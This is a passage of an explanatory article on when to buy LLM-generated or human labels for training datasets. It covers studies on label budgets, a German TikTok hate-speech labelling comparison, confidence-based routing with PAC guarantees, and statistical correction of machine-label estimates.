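Larger models need fewer accurate labels. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, where 70.2% of the cheap labels were right, 256 to 1,024 accurate labels elicited most of the knowledge in Llama-3 70B but were not reliably enough to do so for Llama-3 8B. GPT-4o-mini was 92% accurate after training on ten accurate labels, the minimum for OpenAI's training service, so Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which cheap labels were worth buying for it. They suggest that pretraining already supplies most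 of the answers and that the labels only specify the task. OpenAI's further training may also have made GPT-4o-mini unusually quick to learn the task. The pretraining explanation fits exam questions better than a platform's private definition of sexism, which a model cannot learn in pretraining.

Matta, Huang and colleagues (2025) later found a similar effect of budget in *Optimizing Cost-Efficiency with LLM-Generated Training Data for Conversational Semantic Frame Analysis*. They tested many budgets on the harder task of marking up the meaning of conversations, and found that the smaller the budget, the larger the share that should go to LLM-generated data.

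### Cheap labels first, accurate labels last

A builder who buys both kinds of label could also mix them into one training set, but this often wastes the accurate ones. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) used 1,497 tweets with labels on which two security experts agreed and 11,451 tweets labeled by Llama-3.3-70B. They trained each of four student models on the human labels, on the LLM's labels, and on both sets combined. The combined set gave the best result for only one student, and the other three did better on the human labels alone than on the combined set. The machine labels outnumbered the human ones by nearly eight to one, so a student trained on both probably learned mostly from the machine labels.

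*khammoon* (2026) describes a program that splits Thai text into its smallest meaningful units. After a first round of training on an LLM's labels, a second round on human labels alone gave an F1 score of 99.71, while an even mixture of human and LLM labels gave 99.28. Once the LLM's labels had been corrected twice, the scores were nearly equal, at 99.74 and 99.72. The released program uses the mixture because a model that finishes training on a small set of human labels can forget patterns that the set doesn't contain.

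Another option is to use the human labels to train a machine labeller. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used 500 accurate judgements of which of two chatbot answers is better to train a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The classifier then labelled a much larger set of answers. Student models trained on its labels did about as well as those trained directly on 1,000 to 2,500 accurate labels, two to five times as many as the classifier was trained on.

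### When the machine writes the whole example

Many dataset builders have a model write the item as well as the label. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, measured how much this hurt the performance of models trained on the data, using the LLMs of the time. They gave GPT-3.5 a passage and had it write either a claim with a verdict on whether the passage supports it, or a question with its answer. They then replaced more and more of the human-written examples in a fixed-size training set with synthetic ones, and trained Llama-3 8B on each version.

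On almost all of the eight datasets tested, performance fell only slightly until about 90% of the training examples were synthetic, then dropped sharply. In fully synthetic training sets of 5,000 examples, replacing 125 with human ones reliably improved performance.

To put a price on this, Ashok and May fitted a curve to the results from purely synthetic training sets,

score = a + b × ln(number of examples),

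and used it to look up how many more synthetic examples would match the gain from 200 human ones. On such a curve every further point costs more than the last. If doubling the data adds one point, then a three-point gain from 200 human examples is worth an eightfold increase, for instance from 5,000 synthetic examples to 40,000.

| Dataset | Synthetic examples that match 200 human ones (median) | Synthetic examples per human one |
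|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 237 | 1.2 |
| ROPES (reasoning about a passage) | 6,006 | 30 |
| WANLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 16,905 | 85 |
| FairyTaleQA (questions about stories) | 36,901 | 185 |

On WANLI, human examples are better value if one costs less than 85 synthetic ones. On FEVER, they are hardly worth paying extra for, because performance soon stopped improving with either kind. The larger estimates come from extrapolating a curve a long way, and Ashok and May warn against taking them literally.

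Some of the loss may have little to do with wrong labels. The synthetic questions were longer than the human ones, and the synthetic examples copied more wording from the passage, while people wrote the test examples. The decline also appeared when the training and test examples came from different datasets, so the quirks of one group of annotators do not fully explain it.

The 90% figure is not a general limit, and no study cited here establishes a percentage that is safe to copy. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports stable performance up to 20% synthetic data and a marked decline beyond 30%. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025), performance fell gradually as the synthetic share rose.

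### Hate speech in German TikTok comments

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* comes closer to the choice that builders now face, since it compares capable LLMs with crowd workers at real prices. The researchers collected comments from the official TikTok accounts of six German parties and used an LLM to pick out the 25,974 about immigration. The task was to distinguish comments that are hostile to immigrants from those that criticise immigration policy or are harmless.

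GPT-5.2 labelled all of these comments, and six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of them. At least three workers labelled each comment in a subset of 1,200 of those 5,000, and the majority label became the reference. One worker labelled each of the remaining 3,800, which were for training.

The researchers compared seven training sets. Three were large: the 3,800 human labels, LLM labels for the same number of comments, and LLM labels for all 24,774 comments outside the reference set. The other four contained at most 530 labels, from people or from an LLM, for comments picked at random or by active learning. The 3,800 human labels cost $316, and GPT-5.2's labels for the whole collection cost $28.

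They trained four encoders, small language models suited to sorting text, ten times on each set. Each score below is the average of the F1 scores for hostile comments and for the rest, so both groups count equally even though hostile comments are rarer.

| Student | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGBERT | 72.6 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| gbert-base | 73.5 | 73.6 | 75.9 |
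| xlm-r-base | 72.5 | 72.4 | 75.2 |
| german-bert | 74.0 | 73.6 | 71.8 |

Three of the four student models scored 2.4 to 4.5 points higher when trained on $28 of LLM labels than on $316 of human labels. The fourth, german-bert, did best on human labels and got worse with more GPT-5.2 labels. Given the same instructions, the open model Qwen3.5 produced labels about as useful as the human ones at full size and slightly less useful at 3,800 labels.

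Active learning brought no reliable gain. The researchers tried four ways of choosing comments. The most consistent was to pick the comments on which the student model had the lowest confidence. With human labels, this method averaged 65.8 over training, compared with 64.7 for random choice. The researchers note that an LLM had already removed the irrelevant comments, which left less room for active learning to help. The 530 human labels used for active learning cost $44, while GPT-5.2 produced 47 times as many labels for less.

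The LLM's success depended on how the researchers asked the question. In a pilot, they asked crowd workers only whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and agreement was very low (kappa = 0.175). They then asked two questions instead, whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrays these groups negatively, and counted a comment as hostile only if both answers were yes. This raised agreement among the workers to an alpha between 0.43 and 0.49, which is still only moderate.

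The same change raised GPT-5.2's agreement with the reference labels from 77.3% to 84.4%, mostly because the model flagged fewer harmless comments. It flagged 62% of the comments about welfare with the single question and 34% with the two questions, while people flagged 33%. When trained on 3,800 labels from the single-question prompt, the students scored between 70.3 and 71.0, worse in every case than with human labels.

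Splitting the question may not explain all of the improvement, because the two prompts differ in other ways. The single-question prompt counted opposition to immigration policies as anti-immigrant, which is the confusion the researchers wanted to avoid. The two-question prompt also included the full guidelines and asked for a one-sentence reason for each answer.

### Errors that the student is sure of

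Students trained on LLM labels were more confident when they were wrong. Among students trained on human labels, 2–14% of errors, depending on the encoder, had a confidence score above 0.90. The figure was 11–30% for students trained on all of GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's.

Suppose a moderation team reviews only the comments that the student scores at 0.90 or below, and corrects every mistake among them. On a test set of about 1,020 comments, ModernGBERT's results imply about 222 errors after training on human labels and 177 after training on GPT-5.2's. The review would miss the errors scored above 0.90, which are 13.8% of the human-trained student's errors (about 31) and 29.7% of the GPT-trained student's (about 53). After review, the GPT-trained student would have about 22 more errors than the human-trained one, despite starting with about 45 fewer.

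The contrast varies with the encoder. The shares are 8.9% and 11.3% with gbert-base, but 2.2% and 18.3% with xlm-r-base. A more confident student also leaves fewer comments to review, so the team in this example may simply be doing less work. It could raise its cut-off, but it would need an audit sample to find out that it should.

The researchers attribute the extra confidence to LLM labelling in general, since it appeared with both LLMs and both prompts. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the students trained on LLM labels also had six and a half times as many examples, and more training data can by itself raise a model's confidence. Another possible cause is that six crowd workers with different thresholds give conflicting labels to similar comments, which keeps a student's confidence down, while an LLM labels similar comments consistently.

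One possible remedy is to train the student on the LLM's probabilities ("70% hostile") instead of its bare labels ("hostile"). *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports that small models trained this way were better calibrated than the LLM they learned from. That is encouraging, but the relevant comparison here is with a student trained on bare labels. The LLM's probabilities also will not help much where it is confidently wrong.

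The LLMs' errors were also concentrated in certain topics. Of 51 comments about border control, people marked 33% as hostile, GPT-5.2 marked 82% and Qwen3.5 marked 88%. Under the single-question prompt, the comments that GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged mostly attacked politicians or policies, such as the opening of the border in 2015. Students trained on LLM labels inherited this pattern, with four to five times as many of their false alarms in this topic as its size would predict, compared with 2.4 times for students trained on human labels. Border control made up only about 1% of the test set, and leaving it out changed the average score by at most 0.4 points, so a builder who chose between label sources by F1 score would not notice the problem.

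Other patterns appeared in only one LLM. Qwen3.5 flagged 41% of the comments in a small group that the researchers call rejection rhetoric, while GPT-5.2 and the crowd each flagged 4%. An LLM that matches the crowd's overall rate may still flag different comments. On comments about Islam, the two-question prompt lowered GPT-5.2's rate to 63%, close to the crowd's 66%, but its agreement with the crowd on individual comments fell from 68% to 50%.

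The reference labels are least reliable on these same topics. On border control, pairs of crowd workers agreed only 61% of the time, so some of the machine's apparent errors may be defensible readings. However, an expert who relabelled 120 comments without seeing the other labels agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them and with Qwen3.5 on 75.8%. In 26 of the expert's 29 disagreements with Qwen3.5, the model had flagged a comment that the expert had not.

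The researchers list several other limits. They studied one task in one language, and tested the students on comments from the same accounts and period as the training data. They used GPT-5.2's single-question labels to enrich the human sample with hostile comments, so the choice of test items was not independent of the LLM. The six crowd workers were not experts, and the researchers did not ask about their politics. Neither the human annotators nor the models saw the videos that the comments were posted under. The researchers simulated active learning using labels they had already collected, and the prices date from late 2025.

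### Whether the machine is still the weaker annotator

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from who supplied the expensive labels. Mallen and Belrose deliberately made their cheap labeller weak and treated the datasets' answers as correct, so an accurate label always added information. In the TikTok study, the expensive label was one crowd worker's opinion.

A single worker's label was probably about as reliable as GPT-5.2's two-question label. Pairs of workers agreed on 80.0% of the reference comments. If all the workers were equally good and made independent errors, each would be right about 89% of the time and would match the majority of three others on about 86% of comments. GPT-5.2 matched the majority on 84.4% with two questions and 77.3% with one. The workers' labels and GPT-5.2's two-question labels were also about equally useful for training, and its single-question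 labels were less useful. At 3,800 labels, the four student models averaged 73.2 with human labels, 73.9 with two-question labels and 70.6 with single-question labels.

If cheap labels are as good as expensive ones, there is no trade-off in the training budget, and the money for human labelling is better spent on reference labels and audits. If they are worse, using more of them can still make up the difference. Students trained on the single-question labels scored lower than students trained on the same number of human labels. When trained on the full collection, they scored between 73.9 and 75.1, which matched or beat the students trained on human labels for every encoder except german-bert, where they fell 0.1 points short.

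Experts are harder to replace. The two security specialists in the study by Kurniawan and colleagues agreed with a kappa of 0.89, far above that of the TikTok workers. Models trained on their labels scored 2.9 to 3.3 F1 points higher than models trained on the same number of LLM labels, and 1.1 to 2.3 points higher than models trained on 7.6 times as many. These results may slightly overstate the experts' advantage, because Kurniawan and colleagues dropped the 103 tweets on which the experts disagreed from both the training and the test data. But the LLM labels cost less than 70 cents in total, including the trials to choose an LLM, and many builders would accept a loss of two points at that price.

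Human and LLM labels sometimes have different strengths. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), on matching company reports to accounting rules, compares training on 1,616 human-checked pairs with training on 4,930 pairs on which three LLMs had agreed. The human labels gave better results on rules that appeared in the training data, while the LLM labels gave better results on rules that didn't. However, only 25 rules were absent from the training data, and the differences could be due to chance.

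Machine-generated training data can also be better than human data. *MolmoWeb* (2026), which trains an AI agent to use websites, found that the agent learned more from machine demonstrations than from human demonstrations of the same tasks. The machine demonstrations were more consistent, which made them easier to learn from. For example, they always scrolled by one full screen, while people scrolled by varying amounts.

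A builder can find out which case applies before spending much. Several people label a few hundred items, and the builder compares how often one person's label matches the majority of the others with how often the LLM's label does. If the LLM does worse, the builder trains the student on a quarter, a half and all of an initial batch of machine labels. If the student's score against the human labels is still rising, more machine labels are worth buying. Once the score levels off, the rest of the money should go to accurate labels for the last stage of training. The few hundred items should include enough from each sensitive topic to judge performance on it separately. A random sample of 300 comments from the TikTok collection would include only about three on border control.

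## Sending each item to a human or a machine

A student model can learn well from a dataset with a fair number of wrong labels. But some builders need the labels themselves to be right, because they will test models on the dataset, publish it or reuse it for years. They set an error tolerance, say 5%, and try to meet it with as few human labels as possible, so they pay people to label the items the machine is most likely to have got wrong.

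Builders usually find those items by routing by confidence. They pick a threshold, keep the machine labels with confidence scores above it, and send the other items to people. Suppose a collection of 10,000 comments divides as follows.

| Confidence score | Comments | Wrong machine labels | Running total of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95–1.00 | 4,000 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.90–0.95 | 2,000 | 100 | 140 |
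| 0.80–0.90 | 2,000 | 300 | 440 |
| 0.70–0.80 | 1,000 | 300 | 740 |
| Below 0.70 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,190 |

If people make no mistakes, a 5% tolerance across the whole dataset allows 500 wrong labels, so the builder can set the threshold at 0.80, where 440 of the 8,000 machine labels are wrong. But if the tolerance applies to the machine labels alone, their 5.5% error rate is too high. The threshold then has to rise to about 0.82, assuming the errors are spread evenly within each group. At that threshold, 380 of 7,600 machine labels are wrong, and people have to label another 400 comments.

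Someone building a real dataset can't see the errors in the labels, and taking a model's confidence scores at face value is risky. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) labelled three collections of news texts by keeping GPT-4o's labels wherever its stated confidence was above 90% and using human labels for the rest. Errors in the finished datasets were within the tolerated level for the political leaning of articles, at 3.0%, but reached 7.1% for misinformation and 10.1%, twice the tolerated level, for headlines' stance on global warming.

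### Labelling in rounds

Commercial services such as Amazon's Ground Truth use human labels to set the threshold, though they publish little about how. Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, analyse the general scheme, which runs in rounds:

1. People label a random batch of items for training and another random batch, the validation set, for checking.
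2. The builder trains a classifier on the training labels.
3. The builder compares the classifier's labels with the human ones on the validation set, and looks for the lowest threshold above which the error rate, plus a margin for chance, is within tolerance.
4. The classifier labels every remaining item above that threshold. Those items leave the pool. The validation items above the threshold leave too, so that the validation set still resembles what is left.
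5. People label some of the items with the lowest scores. The builder adds these to the training set and returns to step 2.

The loop ends when the pool is empty. The classifier's own labels never enter its training set.

A classifier that is inaccurate overall can still label most of the points, because each round needs only a region where it is reliable. Vishwakarma and colleagues illustrate this with points on two concentric circles, one class per circle, and a classifier that can only draw a straight line. Even the best line mislabels half the points. But points far enough from the line lie beyond the inner circle, so they all belong to the outer one, and on one side of the line the classifier correctly labels them "outer". The validation labels show that the classifier is accurate in this region, so the loop keeps its labels there and removes those points. The next round's line can then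 cut off another region. With a 1% error tolerance, the loop labelled almost every point and got fewer than 1% wrong. Training a single line by active learning and keeping only its confident labels covered about 25% of the points.

Validation labels are an easily overlooked cost. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that the number that suffices in each round grows as 1 ÷ ε², where ε is the error tolerance, so tightening the tolerance from 5% to 1% takes 25 times as many labels. They also prove that this number is close to the minimum. With too few labels, the true error rate has at least a 25% chance of exceeding the measured one by more than ε.

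The square is a worst case, because the minimum number of labels to check also depends on how variable the errors are, and rare errors vary little. If a random check of labels above the threshold finds no mistakes, 59 labels are enough to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% are wrong, and 299 labels, only about five times as many, are enough to show that fewer than 1% are. A single mistake in the check raises both numbers, and human labels for items below the threshold don't count towards either.

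The number of validation and training labels needed depends on the task. For film reviews that were either positive or negative, 200 validation labels and 500 training labels were enough for the machine to label 68% of the pool, with 2.3% errors against a 5% tolerance. Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 200 classes, needed far more. Each class had its own threshold, so 2,000 validation labels provided only about ten per class, and the system labelled nothing. With 10,000 validation labels and up to 10,000 more for training, it labelled 32% of the pool with 9.0% errors, against a 10% tolerance. Leaving out the margin for chance raised coverage to 44%, but 13.4% of those labels were wrong.

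Training costs money too. A forerunner called MCAL, which Qiu, Chintalapudi and Govindan (2020) describe in *Minimum Cost Active Labeling*, minimises

total cost = price of a human label × number of items that people label + cost of training the classifier,

subject to a limit on the share of wrong labels. After each round it fits curves to the error rates and training costs so far, forecasts the total cost of going on, and stops when more human training labels would cost more than they save. On the easiest of three image collections, MCAL left the labelling to the classifier. It gave the classifier a little over half of a harder one, CIFAR-10, and sent almost all of CIFAR-100, the hardest, to people. At best it was six times cheaper than human labelling.

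### A guarantee for one dataset

A builder who uses an LLM often can't retrain it, so the loop shrinks to a single round. Candès and colleagues designed their method for this situation. They call a dataset's labels probably approximately correct (PAC) if

P(share of wrong labels ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the risk that the builder accepts of missing the target. With ε and α both at 5%, at least 95 in 100 runs of the procedure produce a dataset with no more than 5% wrong labels. The only chance involved is in which items the procedure draws for checking, so the guarantee needs no assumptions about how good the model is or whether its scores mean anything.

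People first label a random sample of the whole collection, including items with high scores. For each possible threshold, the builder counts the sampled items that lie above it and have a wrong machine label. Dividing by the sample size gives p, an estimate of the share of the whole dataset that would be wrong at that threshold. Adding a margin for chance gives an upper bound, which for a sample of 500 and a 5% risk is approximately

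p + 1.645 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ 500).

The builder starts at the highest score and lowers the threshold until the upper bound exceeds ε. People label everything from that point down. With 18 wrong labels in the sample, p is 3.6% and the bound is just under 5%. A 19th wrong label raises the bound to 5.2%. In the collection of 10,000 comments, the bound would typically exceed ε about three-quarters of the way through the 0.80–0.90 group. The machine would then label about 7,500 comments, compared with about 8,200 if the builder could see every error.

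Candès and colleagues prove that the builder can try thousands of thresholds, each with a 5% risk of error, without making each test stricter, as would normally be necessary because some would pass by luck. Wrong machine labels can only accumulate as the threshold falls, so there is one critical point at which the true share of errors first exceeds ε. The builder can end up with a bad dataset only if the test passes at that point, which requires the upper bound to be within ε although the true share is above it. The probability of this is at most α. A faulty bound before the critical point does no harm, because the true share of errors is still within ε there.

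They tested the method on GPT-4o's labels for the three text tasks and on an image classifier's labels for two versions of ImageNet, with ε and α both set to 5%. They ran each test 1,000 times, and the last column gives the error rate that 95% of runs did not exceed.

| Task | Error with machine labels only | Expert labels saved | Error with routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning of articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
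| Stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| ImageNet | 21.7% | 59.6% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet v2 | 35.3% | 39.1% | 4.7% |

The number of expert labels saved depends on how well the scores separate right labels from wrong ones, and accuracy alone doesn't predict it. GPT-4o made fewer errors on misinformation than on global warming, but using it saved fewer expert labels on misinformation.

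The guarantee also covers only the dataset as a whole, so the machine labels alone can have a much higher error rate. All the remaining errors are in the machine-labelled part, which for political leaning was about 14% of the articles and rarely more than 20%. In a run where 4.1% of the dataset was wrong, roughly 20–30% of the machine labels were therefore wrong, but the dataset met its tolerance because people had labelled the rest.

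A builder who needs the machine labels themselves to be accurate can apply the tolerance to them alone. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents Conformal Labeling, a method that compares the score of each new label with the scores of known mistakes in a human-labelled sample. It accepts the label only if few of those mistakes scored as high, and the cut-off depends on how often the model is wrong overall. On questions from medical entrance exams, where the model Qwen3-32B was wrong 33% of the time, the method accepted 38% of its answers at a 10% tolerance, and 9.9% of those were wrong. The method guarantees the tolerance only on average over many runs, so the error rate in a single dataset can exceed it.

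All of these guarantees assume that human labels are correct. In the TikTok study, a single crowd worker was probably right about 89% of the time. If such workers label 2,500 of the 10,000 comments, they add about 275 errors, or 2.75% of the dataset, which the guarantee doesn't include. The number is probably higher, since routing sends people the hardest comments.

### Routing between several models

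A second model can save more expert labels if it is confident about different items. On the political leaning of articles, GPT-4o alone saved 14% of the expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%, but Candès and colleagues saved about 42% by training a router to choose between them. They trained the router to minimise the number of items that go to an expert, not simply to pick the more accurate model, because a model that is always right but reports low confidence saves nothing. Its items fall below the threshold and go to people anyway. They also trained a new confidence score along with the router, so some of the gain may come from the better score. Training the router requires a small set of fully labelled items.

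*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a third source of labels and a second threshold. A fast model labels the items with the highest confidence, a slower model that reasons at length labels the middle group, and people label the rest. The builder tries many pairs of thresholds on a human-labelled sample and chooses the cheapest pair whose upper bound on the error rate is within tolerance. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, HyPAC cut the cost by 78.5% at a 5% tolerance, and 4.0% of the answers were wrong on average.

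That is much more than the 14–60% that Candès and colleagues saved, mostly because the test was different. On the same problems, PAC labelling with only one of the two models saved 71% with the fast model and 67% with the slow one, so the third source added about 8 points. (It added 11 points on a set of programming problems and less than one on general knowledge questions.) The fast model solved 91.8% of the problems and the slow one 96.0%, so a builder could have accepted every answer from the slow model with only 4% errors.

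The two papers also measure savings differently. Candès and colleagues counted the share of items that no expert labelled. Zeng and colleagues measured cost in tokens, the word fragments that a model generates, and counted a human label as 32,768 tokens, the longest answer they allowed. That figure may be far from what a person would charge. They also left out the cost of choosing the thresholds, which took human labels for about 270 of the 300 problems they set aside from the full 500. Including those labels would reduce the saving across all 500 problems to roughly 36%, though 270 labels would add little to the cost of labelling 100,000 items.

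The argument that no correction is needed is also weaker with two thresholds. A single threshold can only move from safer to riskier, but if the builder raises one of two thresholds and lowers the other, it may be unclear which pair is safer, so there is no single critical point. The proof in *HyPAC* goes through the pairs from the riskiest down and stops at the first that passes, which seems to give several bad pairs a chance to pass by luck. In the tests, average errors stayed within tolerance, but the 95th percentile of error across runs sometimes exceeded it. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the approximate formula they used for the upper bound.

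### Second opinions and limited annotators

If a model's confidence scores are unreliable, another model can look for its mistakes. In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label six datasets of pictures, short texts and questions about medical scans. A critic model then estimated the chance that each label was wrong, and people relabelled the items most likely to be wrong until the budget ran out. On most datasets, the best critic was a different model from the labeller. Lin and colleagues suggest testing the available models on a small human-labelled sample, then using the most accurate as the labeller and the runner-up as the critic. Developers target human corrections in a similar way when machines judge chatbot answers for safety training.

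Lin and colleagues also trained student models on the corrected labels, with GPT-4o as both labeller and critic. Human labels made up 10% to 34% of each dataset. The students were 0.1 to 3.3 percentage points less accurate than students trained entirely on human labels, compared with 2.9 to 10.2 points for students trained on uncorrected machine labels. However, they set the share of human labels equal to GPT-4o's actual error rate on each dataset, which a builder would need an audit sample to estimate. The method also doesn't guarantee any limit on the remaining errors.

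The items a machine is least confident about may also be hard for people, so sending people those items isn't always the best use of their time. Suppose a machine has a 60% chance of labelling one comment correctly and a person has a 65% chance. On a second comment, the machine has a 75% chance and the person has a 95% chance. If the person has time for only one, routing by confidence sends them the first comment, and the expected number of correct labels is 0.65 + 0.75 = 1.40. Sending them the second comment instead gives 0.60 + 0.95 = 1.55.

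Linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best allocation within limits, can make this choice for thousands of items and many annotators at once. If p_ij is the chance that annotator j labels item i correctly, and x_ij is 1 when that annotator gets the item and 0 otherwise, the program maximises

the sum of p_ij × x_ij over all items and annotators,

while giving each item to one annotator and keeping each annotator within a set number of items. Moriyama, Nakayama and Baba (2026), in *Task Assignment meets Annotator Modeling*, estimate the chances from features of the items, for crowd workers and LLMs alike. Their assignments were about as accurate as those of other methods and also respected the limits. The difficulty is in estimating p_ij for people, which takes items that several of them have labelled.

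### Two thousand harmful comments

An error tolerance for the whole dataset does not restrict which items can be wrong. Suppose a platform has 100,000 comments, of which 2% are harmful, and sets a tolerance of 5%. That allows 5,000 errors, but only 2,000 comments are harmful, so the machine could miss all of them and the dataset would still meet the tolerance.

PAC labelling would not prevent this. A model that confidently marked everything as harmless would get about ten labels wrong in a random sample of 500 comments, which gives an upper bound of 3.0% on its error rate. The bound never reaches 5%, so people would label nothing beyond the sample. The finished dataset would satisfy the guarantee but identify only about ten harmful comments out of 2,000. A real LLM would probably do much better, but the guarantee would be the same.

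One reply is to set a separate tolerance for each class. The builder has to limit the share of truly harmful comments that the machine misses. Limiting errors to 5% of the comments marked harmless would achieve nothing, because only 2% of those are wrong in this example. A 5% limit on missed harmful comments would allow the machine to miss 100, or 0.1% of the collection. To show with 95% confidence that the machine meets this limit, the builder needs human labels for about 3,000 randomly chosen comments, with no missed comment among them. The labels would cost about $250 at the crowd rate in the TikTok study and $12,000 at the $4 per item that one medical project paid physicians. Even if the machine had missed only 50 harmful comments, the sample would have a 78% chance of including at least one, and the builder would then have to buy more labels.

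Candès and colleagues' method can make the check cheaper by sampling some items at a higher rate than others. The builder can check more of the comments that are likely to be harmful, such as those other users have reported, and give each one less weight in the estimate. This helps only to the extent that the builder can guess where the missed comments are.

Separate tolerances for groups, such as topics or dialects, are easier to apply because the builder may know an item's group before anyone labels it. Huang and colleagues extend Conformal Labeling to support them. But each group needs its own sample, so 20 groups with 500 checks each take 10,000 human labels. The risks also add up across groups, because errors accumulate in a single order only within a group. If each of 20 groups has an independent 5% risk of exceeding its tolerance, the chance that at least one does is 64%. To keep the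 overall risk to 5%, the builder must allow each group only 0.25%, which requires wider margins and more human labels.

For a small group, having people label everything is often simpler. If border control made up 1% of the whole TikTok collection, as it did in the test set, that would be about 260 comments, and three crowd workers could label them all for about $65.

### Confident mistakes

Routing works badly when a model is most confident where it is wrong. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model is always wrong about one group of items but very confident, and always right about another but unsure. Suppose the first group makes up 1,000 of 10,000 items and the tolerance is 5%. The builder starts with the highest scores, so the first 500 machine labels are all wrong and use up the whole tolerance. People then label the other 9,500 items, 9,000 of which the machine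 had labelled correctly. The guarantee holds, but every machine label in the dataset is wrong and the builder has saved only 5% of the human labels. (With a margin for chance, the builder would stop even sooner.)

If the confidently mislabelled group has only 300 items, the errors come to 3% of the dataset. With a sample of 500, the upper bound is typically about 4.3%, so the threshold falls to its minimum and the machine labels everything. The builder saves almost all the human labels, but nearly all the items in the group still keep their wrong label.

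Candès and colleagues correct misleading scores by calibrating them within groups. The builder has people label a small sample, divides it by group and by range of scores, and compares the average score in each cell with the share of the model's labels that are right. If GPT-5.6 Terra gave its "sexist" labels on religious advice a score of 0.9 but only 40% of them were right, the builder would lower those scores to 0.4 and send the comments to people. Groups can overlap, so the builder repeats the adjustments until no cell is off by more than a set amount. When Candès and colleagues divided news articles into five groups by the politics of their source, with three ranges of scores in each, the share of expert labels saved rose from 13.7% to 16.7%. This modest gain depends on choosing groups in which the model's confidence is misleading.

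Random checks among the confident labels can reveal groups the builder hadn't thought of. The PAC sample already includes such checks, but the method only counts the errors. If the machine confidently mislabels a type of comment that makes up 0.5% of the collection, a sample of 500 will contain two or three examples, too few to affect the threshold much. A person who reads them may notice what they have in common, search for similar comments and send those to annotators. These checks are especially important when a student model trained on LLM labels routes the items, because more of its errors can have high confidence scores.

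### When the data change

The PAC guarantee covers only one fixed collection. If a platform sets a threshold in January and still uses it on new comments in June, the guarantee doesn't cover the June labels. The guarantees for HyPAC and Conformal Labeling also require new items to resemble the human-labelled sample.

Zeng and colleagues set HyPAC's thresholds on ordinary ImageNet pictures, then applied them to pictures whose brightness they had altered by increasing amounts. At a 5% error tolerance, the error rate stayed between 4.1% and 4.5%, but the saving in labelling costs fell from 41% with the mildest change to 21% with the most severe. This is probably because the classifiers became less confident as they became less accurate, so HyPAC sent more pictures to people.

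A shift that leaves confidence high is more dangerous. Suppose 3% of a platform's machine labels are wrong in January. By June, users have adopted a new coded insult, which appears in 5% of the comments above the threshold, and the model marks all of these as harmless with a score of 0.97. Almost 8% of the machine labels are now wrong, but the scores look normal and the model sends people no more comments than before. If people had been labelling 200 random comments from above the threshold each week, they would have found about 6 errors a week in January and about 16 in June.

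## Using a small human sample to correct estimates from machine labels

Random checks like those 200 comments a week also show how far off a machine's labels are, so a builder can use the checks to correct totals based on those labels. This is often enough, because many projects only need an overall number, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are harmful or the slope of a regression, and can tolerate wrong labels on individual items.

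### Adding back the average gap

Take the platform whose model estimated that 9.25% of comments were hateful when the true figure was 5%. Suppose it pays people to label a random 2,000 of its 10,000 comments. A typical sample contains 100 hateful comments, of which the model missed 10, and 1,900 harmless ones, of which it flagged 95. If each miss counts as +1, each false alarm as −1 and every other comment as 0, the average difference between human and machine labels is (10 − 95) ÷ 2,000 = −4.25%. Adding this to the model's 9.25% gives 5%.

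Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and have developed it quickly since 2023. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, give a version in which some items can be likelier than others to go to a person. Write G for an item's machine label, H for its human label and π for the chance that a person labels it. The estimate is the average, over all items, of

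G + (H − G) ÷ π if a person labelled the item, and G if not.

An item with π = 0.1 has a one in ten chance of being in the human sample. When it is, the gap between its human label H and its machine label G is multiplied by ten and added to the sum. On average, the item contributes G + (H − G) = H. The machine label cancels out, so the estimate is unbiased even if every machine label is wrong. The machine's errors affect only how much the estimate varies from one sample to the next.

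The argument requires every item to have a known, nonzero chance of being labeled by a person. Routing by confidence breaks this rule if nobody checks the labels above the threshold. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves a related result for ranking chatbots by human preference. If the chance of asking people about a pair of chatbots shrinks towards zero, the estimate for that pair loses its usual precision, even when an LLM judge (an LLM that scores other models' answers) is used. The builder should also finish adjusting the prompt before drawing the sample. Otherwise the machine will look more accurate on the sample than it is elsewhere.

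The human labels must also be accurate, because the correction moves the estimate to what the human labellers would have found if they had labelled the whole collection. If crowd workers mislabel a random 11% of comments, as those in the TikTok study may have done, they will estimate a true share of 5% as about 15%. Taking the majority vote of three such workers would still give an estimate of 8%. For rare categories, a small sample labelled by experts may be a better use of money.

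An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical testing. It uses the machine's hit rate and false alarm rate, which are 90% and 5% on the platform:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false alarm rate) = (9.25% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 5%.

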